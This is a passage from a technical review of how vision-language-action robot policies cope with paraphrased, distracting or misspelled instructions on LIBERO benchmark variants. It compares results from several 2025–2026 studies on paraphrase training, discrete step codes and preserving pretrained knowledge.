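*Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for each suite. Five crowd workers reworded each LIBERO instruction, and experts removed versions that changed the meaning. The table shows success with the original and human wording for OpenVLA, π0 and UniAct, a policy built on a model with half a billion parameters.

| Suite | OpenVLA: original | OpenVLA: human | UniAct: original | UniAct: human | π0: original | π0: human |
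|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 77.5% | 58.2% | 67.5% | 41.7% | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Object | 87.3% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 44.6% | 97.5% | 89.7% |
| Spatial | 85.3% | 58.0% | 79.0% | 50.5% | 96.7% | 88.0% |
| Long | 51.7% | 36.0% | 46.5% | 18.8% | 88.5% | 79.3% |

π0 lost the most in Goal, as one would expect if it could use the scene elsewhere. UniAct lost the most in Object, where it could have succeeded without reading the name of the grocery item. An unfamiliar sentence can therefore interfere with a policy even when the scene already shows what to do. This helps explain why the fall on LIBERO-Plus is larger than failures in Goal alone would predict.

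π0's 13-point loss in Goal is also smaller than any loss in LIBERO-Para. The policies differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it would make sense if people usually choose milder rewordings than LIBERO-Para's combinations. Moskalenko and colleagues note that the workers often added words such as "please" and "could", which leave the object's name alone.

The researchers also put irrelevant words before or after the unchanged command. This often lowered success more than rewording did. In Goal, π0's success fell to 44.8% when they added an unrelated sentence of seven to ten words, such as one about gloomy weather. A policy that only picked out "wine bottle" and "cabinet" would have ignored the weather, so keyword matching alone can't explain this result.

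Keywords still seem to matter. π0 scored 77.9% in Goal when an unrelated phrase of three to five words was added to the command, but 55.6% when the phrase was the same length and described where objects were, such as "the bowl is in the basket". LIBERO's commands have no punctuation, so the added phrase ran straight into the command, which probably made the instruction harder to understand than it would be in speech.

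### Synonyms, omissions and typing errors

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests four changes to the instruction, each at three strengths, across the 40 tasks of the four suites. The changes replace words with synonyms, remove details about attributes and positions, add one to three distracting clauses, or introduce typing errors. For comparison, the paper also tests disturbances to the images, the robot's movements and other parts of the system.

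The table gives results for five of the seven policies tested. The language columns show results for the strongest version of each change, while the image column shows results for the faintest noise added to the camera image.

| Policy | No disturbance | Faintest image noise | Synonyms | Details removed | Distracting clauses | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 74.0% | 68.5% | 64.0% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
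| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 66.0% | 61.0% | 40.5% | 61.5% | 42.5% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 38.5% | 60.5% | 24.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 64.5% | 56.5% | 61.0% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 32.5% |

π0.5 scored 28.5 points lower when its instructions used synonyms. It also scored 23 points lower with the faintest image noise, and about the same with a slight change in brightness. Such different disturbances are unlikely to cause similar losses by themselves, so something else that differed between the disturbed and undisturbed trials probably contributed. Chen, Li and colleagues don't identify it.

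Compared with the image noise, synonyms lowered success by only 1 to 8 points. Each score comes from 200 trials, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. The small effect fits the explanation for LIBERO-Plus, because three-quarters of these tests also used suites where the scene usually reveals the task.

Removing details harmed most policies more, but it tests something different. Without the word "middle", "open the middle drawer of the cabinet" no longer specifies which drawer to open. A failure then reflects the missing information, and a policy that succeeds may only have guessed the usual task from the scene.

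The strangest result is OpenVLA-OFT's 0% success rate on commands with distracting clauses. A single added clause reduced its success rate to 0.5%, although the original command was still there. This kind of policy can complete most trials in three of the four suites with no instruction, so the added text must have disrupted its behaviour. A problem with how the software formats long instructions could also cause such a complete failure, and the researchers list formatting among the things to check.

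### Varying the wording on a real robot

All of these paraphrase results come from simulation. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested π0 and π0.5 on a real robot arm in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, as baselines for their own system, which writes robot programs. They gave each policy ten trials per task and changed both the wording and the object positions from trial to trial.

π0.5 put a block in a basket in all ten trials and a banana on a plate in nine, so it handled at least some changes of wording in simple tasks. It put a baseball in a bucket in only two. The researchers write that both policies performed inconsistently depending on the phrasing, but they don't report success for each wording. Because the objects moved as well, the scores can't show how many of the failures came from the language. Repeating each phrasing with the objects in the same positions would separate the two.

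## Does more varied wording in training remove the failure?

Training on paraphrases can remove most of the drop in success that rewording causes, at least when the test sentences resemble the added ones. In the best-controlled experiment, rewording had cut a policy's success rate from 86% to 48%. After about an hour of further training on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions, rewording no longer measurably reduced the policy's success. This is good evidence that narrow wording contributes to the failure, but weaker evidence that it is the whole cause, because the same training might also restore language knowledge that the model lost while learning to control a robot.

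### What an ideal experiment would hold fixed

If narrow wording leads a policy to use sentences as labels, adding wordings should reduce its failures even when nothing else changes. An ideal experiment would work as follows:

1. Make several copies of one set of demonstrations, identical except that they have 1, 5, 20 or 100 wordings per task.
2. Train the same model on each copy for the same number of steps, and repeat this with several random seeds.
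3. Test every policy with the original sentences and with new paraphrases written by people, in scenes where only the instruction identifies the task.
4. Give every policy the instruction for a different task in the same scene, to check that it still uses language.

The copy with one wording per task is the control. Without it, an improvement might come from the extra training.

None of the studies below meets all these conditions. They also don't compare a range of wording counts, so the number of wordings a task needs is unknown.

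### New sentences for the same demonstrations

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. They started with released versions of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT that had been trained on one sentence per task. They trained these further with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, keeping the demonstrations the same but replacing each instruction with one of 21 paraphrases. They also trained a control for the same number of steps with the original sentences.

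| Policy and suite | Further training | Original wording | Paraphrases from the training pool | Withheld paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | none | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| | original sentences | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| | paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | none | 76.0% | 39.2% | not tested |
| | original sentences | 78.0% | 34.4% | not tested |
| | paraphrases | 78.4% | 74.4% | not tested |
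| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | none | 100% | 89.6% | 92.0% |
| | original sentences | 97.2% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| | paraphrases | 96.8% | 96.8% | 94.8% |

Extra training on the original sentences left the loss almost unchanged, so the new wordings must account for the improvement. A second random seed gave similar results on Spatial. The retrained OpenVLA still used its instruction. When the researchers gave it the sentence for another Spatial task, it completed the original task in 2.8% of trials, compared with 2.4% before retraining.

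The training error shows the problem even more directly. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct output, here the recorded action. Before the further training, it was 0.0002 with the original sentence and 2.68 with a paraphrase, although the image and the correct movement were the same. The policy therefore typically gave each part of the correct action a probability of about 99.98% with the original sentence and 7% with the paraphrase. We would expect this gap if training had fitted the policy's response to one sentence without constraining its response to others.

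A policy that simply memorized 21 more phrasings per task would also do well on paraphrases from the training pool, so the withheld paraphrases are the more important test. They are more conversational, with polite phrases and openers, but the evaluation used only three per task. The original OpenVLA also performed better on them than on the paraphrases in the training pool.

All these paraphrases had to preserve the objects and their properties, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a policy can learn that "cooktop" means the stove. The loss that Li and colleagues removed was only about 10 points for OpenVLA-OFT on Goal, compared with about 33 on LIBERO-Para, where many sentences rename objects.

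One of the researchers also checked 240 test paraphrases and judged that 78 changed the task. Leaving those out hardly affected the results, so poor paraphrases don't explain the improvement.

### A small code between language and movement

Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026), in *CoBoVLA*, tested a remedy on all of LIBERO-Para, including its renamed objects. Their policy has 250 million parameters and three parts:

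1. A text encoder turns the instruction into a step code of six numbers, each chosen from 32 options.
2. A planner uses the step code and the camera images to predict a series of action codes, which stand for short movements such as reaching forward or closing the gripper.
3. An actor turns the action codes and images into motor commands. It never receives the instruction or the step code.

The encoder learned from 27,222 paraphrases written by the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5. These cover LIBERO's 40 instructions and 191 new instructions that combine the same actions and objects but have no demonstrations. Each LIBERO-Goal task has 105 to 117 wordings. Training used the code for one paraphrase to predict the code for another paraphrase of the same instruction.

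CoBoVLA completed 91.4% of trials with LIBERO-Goal's original sentences and 81.1% with LIBERO-Para's paraphrases. That 10.3-point loss is smaller than any reported for earlier policies on the full benchmark, although Arora and colleagues tried each paraphrase once instead of five times.

They also ran several policies on smaller samples of 100 trials with the original wording and 200 with LIBERO-Para. SmolVLA is an ordinary small VLA with about 600 million parameters.

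| Policy | Original wording | LIBERO-Para sample |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 83% | 8% |
| SmolVLA, further trained on the same paraphrases | 67% | 36.5% |
| CoBoVLA | 94% | 78.5% |
| Ablation: planner with discrete step codes | 93% | 77% |
| Ablation: planner with continuous vectors | 82% | 65.5% |

The two SmolVLA rows are the closest to the ideal experiment because they use the same model and tasks. Before the extra training, SmolVLA did no better on paraphrases than a policy that ignores its instruction. After training on over a hundred wordings per task, it succeeded more than four times as often but still failed nearly two-thirds of the time.

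The experiment has no control that continued training on the original sentences, so the paraphrases may not have caused the fall from 83% to 67%. In Li and colleagues' study, the control's score with the original wording fell about as much as the score of the policy trained on paraphrases.

CoBoVLA did much better than SmolVLA with the same paraphrases, but it also has a different text encoder, a separate planner and extra training on states from its own attempts at the tasks. No version of its encoder was trained on just one sentence per task, so the results don't separate the effect of the wordings from that of the design.

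The last two rows test whether the codes need to be discrete. In the continuous version, the planner received the encoder's vectors without rounding to the nearest codes. Rounding raised both scores but did not make the policy less sensitive to paraphrases, which lowered success by about 16 points either way. Each planner had only one training run.

### A remedy that keeps the task identifier

CoBoVLA has the form π(*o*, *c*) = *f*(*o*, *k*(*c*)) by design. Only the step code reaches the planner, so two sentences with the same code have the same effect on the robot. Training on more varied wording leaves this bottleneck in place and teaches the encoder to map many more sentences to the right code.

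Using instructions as identifiers need not be a defect when the list of tasks is fixed. The failure comes from a mapping from sentences to tasks that covers too few sentences. This is consistent with the 95.8% success rate on LIBERO that Arora and colleagues cite for MINERVA, which receives only task numbers.

The codes themselves show how little of an instruction's meaning such a policy needs:

| Instruction | Step code |
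|---|---|
| put the bowl on top of the cabinet | 16 16 16 27 16 16 |
| put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet | 16 16 16 17 16 16 |
| put the bowl on the plate | 13 13 13 27 13 13 |
| put the wine bottle on the rack | 13 13 13 17 13 13 |
| turn on the stove | 12 12 12 27 12 12 |

Arora and colleagues interpret the repeated number as the goal and the fourth number as the object. This interpretation fits the cabinet, which has 16 in both instructions. But 13 goes with both the plate and the rack, and 27 appears in "turn on the stove", which doesn't involve a bowl. The codes distinguish the ten tasks, but they don't give each object and place a consistent number. If someone asked the robot to put the bowl on the rack, combining the bowl's 27 with the rack's 13 would give the code for putting it on the plate.

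However, CoBoVLA can combine whole tasks, but only ones it already knows. When one sentence asked for two such tasks in sequence, it completed both in 48.8% of 160 trials, without any demonstrations of such sequences. SmolVLA didn't complete the first task in any of 80 trials.

The codes also help show whether a robot that fails on a paraphrase is doing another known task, which the path analysis in LIBERO-Para left open. The encoder produced the correct code for 84.5% of the paraphrases, and the robot then succeeded 91.0% of the time. In 181 trials, the encoder produced another task's code. The robot failed in all of them, and in 175 the planner followed the other task's plan. For example, when paraphrases of "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" called the cabinet a "sideboard", the encoder produced the code for putting the bowl on the plate in 32 of 34 cases.

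But in another 417 trials, the code belonged to none of the ten tasks, and the robot still succeeded in about a third of them. Even with a small set of codes, unfamiliar wording doesn't always select a known task.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a simpler method, similar to projection in BabyAI, that replaces each paraphrase with the closest original instruction before giving it to an existing policy. If that policy succeeds 98% of the time on the original instructions, the method would have to pick the right instruction for about 83% of LIBERO-Para's paraphrases to match CoBoVLA. In Li and colleagues' study, a program that compared three-letter sequences picked the right instruction for at least 92.9% of each type of LIBERO-Goal paraphrase. LIBERO-Para would be harder because it renames objects, but 83% may still be achievable.

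### Twenty wordings per instruction

In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used fewer wordings, with 20 variants of each of 40 LIBERO instructions (800 in total) for a model with 0.9 billion parameters. The variants change verbs, add polite phrases and replace some object names, such as "cooktop" for "stove". During training, a variant replaced the original instruction 80% of the time.

When the researchers trained the model without the instruction variants, its success on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions fell by 12.3 points, while its scores on the benchmark's six other kinds of disturbance did not change. This comparison isolates the effect of wording well, because a general improvement in robot control would probably have changed the other scores too. However, the researchers trained each version only once, and they tested on LIBERO-Spatial, where the scene helps some policies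 a lot.

CoTinyVLA's overall scores are less informative about wording because, besides training on varied instructions, it receives 16 images at each step and learns from a much larger model how to write plans. It succeeded 83.7% of the time on reworded Goal instructions, compared with 56.6% for the strongest earlier policy in the comparison. On reworded LIBERO-Long instructions, however, it scored 68.9%, while the best earlier policy scored 94.8%, so the varied instructions didn't make it more robust than other policies on every set of tasks.

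The written plans may partly explain why the variants help. The larger model wrote one plan for each demonstration, so CoTinyVLA had to learn to produce the same plan from different wordings. These plans resemble CoBoVLA's step code but are in ordinary language. Replacing the plan with an empty or contradictory one lowered success by 40 to 45 points, so the robot's actions depend on the plan.

### Longer descriptions instead of paraphrases

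*How to Instruct Your Robot*, a dense-annotation study by Kim and colleagues, also changed the language without adding demonstrations. A vision-language model wrote four descriptions of each recorded clip, covering the motion, the scene, the arm's pose and the purpose of the step. The researchers trained policies with each kind of description, keeping the design, images and actions the same.

On the MolmoSpaces benchmarks, a VLA based on π0.5 succeeded 44% of the time on average with the short task label alone. The average was 46% with descriptions of the motion, 47% with descriptions of the scene, 44% with descriptions of the arm's pose and 48% with descriptions of the purpose. On RoboCasa, the researchers added a second model that wrote a suitable description for each task during the test, which raised success by 5 points over the short label.

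These descriptions add information instead of rewording the instruction. A two-sentence account of how the hand approaches the handle is not a paraphrase of "open the drawer". In the RoboCasa result, the policy also had the extra description when it acted. The gains are therefore evidence that richer language can improve control, but they don't show whether a policy would respond better to "pull the drawer out".

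### Did fine-tuning damage what the model already knew?

The main rival explanation is that fine-tuning on a small amount of robot data damages the pretrained model's knowledge of paraphrases. If so, protecting that knowledge should help even when the training data has only one wording per task.

In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that direct fine-tuning on robot data often disrupts what a model has already learned. They keep a frozen copy of the vision encoder beside a trainable one, write actions as character strings so that they resemble text, and mix image-and-text data into the robot training. They report better generalisation to "novel instructions" in simulation and on a real robot. Novel instructions can mean new tasks as well as new wordings, so this result isn't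 evidence about paraphrases specifically.

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) concerns VLAs in which a newly added part outputs the actions. This part starts with random weights, and its training signal normally changes the pretrained model too. The researchers block that signal from reaching the pretrained model, and also continue training the model on image-and-text data. In their experiments, including a table-clearing task, policies trained with these methods followed language better than π0 did.

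Here, "following language" means that the robot attempts the task named in its instruction. A policy that recognises only familiar wordings could also do this. The result fits the rival explanation but does not test that explanation's prediction about paraphrases.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) freezes the vision encoder and the lower half of the language model's layers, and mixes image captions into robot training. Captions describe objects and their positions in more varied language than robot commands do, so they could plausibly help with synonyms. But the stated aim is to preserve general features, not to handle rewording. Freezing weights also doesn't always help, since the frozen version of π0.5 did worse on LIBERO-Para than the fully trained one.

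The paraphrase experiments provide some indirect evidence. If training on a few sentences steadily erased knowledge of other wordings, Li and colleagues' controls should have become worse at paraphrases. They showed no clear change on Spatial, where one control improved by 3.2 points and another fell by 4.4. However, most of the damage could have occurred before these experiments began.

After training on only 210 paraphrases, OpenVLA also learned to handle wordings withheld from training. That is far too few paraphrases to teach a model English from scratch, so OpenVLA probably still had much of the necessary knowledge but hadn't connected it with the right actions.

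Another result suggests that narrow wording in training is not the whole explanation. Arora and colleagues cite a LIBERO-Para score of 72.5% for ParaVLA, a small policy that was trained only on the original instructions but processes the meaning of the task separately from the images. VLA-Adapter, which was also trained on one wording per task, scored 46.3%. How a policy uses its text encoder can therefore make a large difference even when the training instructions are equally narrow.

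Researchers could separate the explanations by training four versions of one VLA, with one or many wordings per task and with or without protection for the pretrained model during fine-tuning. If protection alone greatly improved the LIBERO-Para score, damage from fine-tuning would be a major cause of the failure. If protection helped only when combined with many wordings, the policy would also need examples that connect different sentences with the same actions.

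### Did the test sentences resemble the training sentences?

Language models wrote the paraphrases in all these tests, and models tend to reword sentences in similar ways. A policy might therefore do well on a supposedly new paraphrase because its training data included a nearly identical one. Such a policy would have memorized more wordings for each task, but it might still fail on the sentences that people use.

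Li and colleagues kept one set of paraphrases entirely out of training and asked for that set to be written in a different style. But Claude Opus 5 wrote both the training and the withheld sentences, following the same rules to keep objects and goals unchanged, and another Claude model checked them. The researchers say human-written sentences would be a stronger test.

CoBoVLA separates training and test wording better, because Claude wrote its training sentences and Gemini wrote LIBERO-Para. Arora and colleagues also removed 74 training paraphrases that matched a test sentence exactly, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. If all 74 were for the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, as seems likely, about one in fifteen of Claude's paraphrases for those tasks was identical to one of Gemini's. Many more probably differ from a test sentence by only a word, and this check would not remove them.

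Lee and colleagues tested CoTinyVLA on LIBERO-Plus's rewordings instead of their own 800 variants. They don't describe any comparison between the two sets in their main text, and they acknowledge they haven't established that their variants mean the same as the originals.

CoBoVLA's evaluation accidentally included a small test with wordings from another source. LIBERO's task files contain alternative wordings for five of the ten Goal tasks, such as "open the middle layer of the drawer", and some versions of the software use them by mistake. With these wordings, CoBoVLA's success fell from 46 of 50 trials to 28, a loss of 36 percentage points, and SmolVLA's fell from 37 to 11.

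The "middle layer" wording is odd, and with only five sentences, one or two bad ones could cause much of the drop. Still, CoBoVLA lost over three times as much on these sentences as on LIBERO-Para, so its LIBERO-Para score may overstate how well it would handle ordinary requests. The rewordings that Moskalenko and colleagues collected from crowd workers would make a better test.
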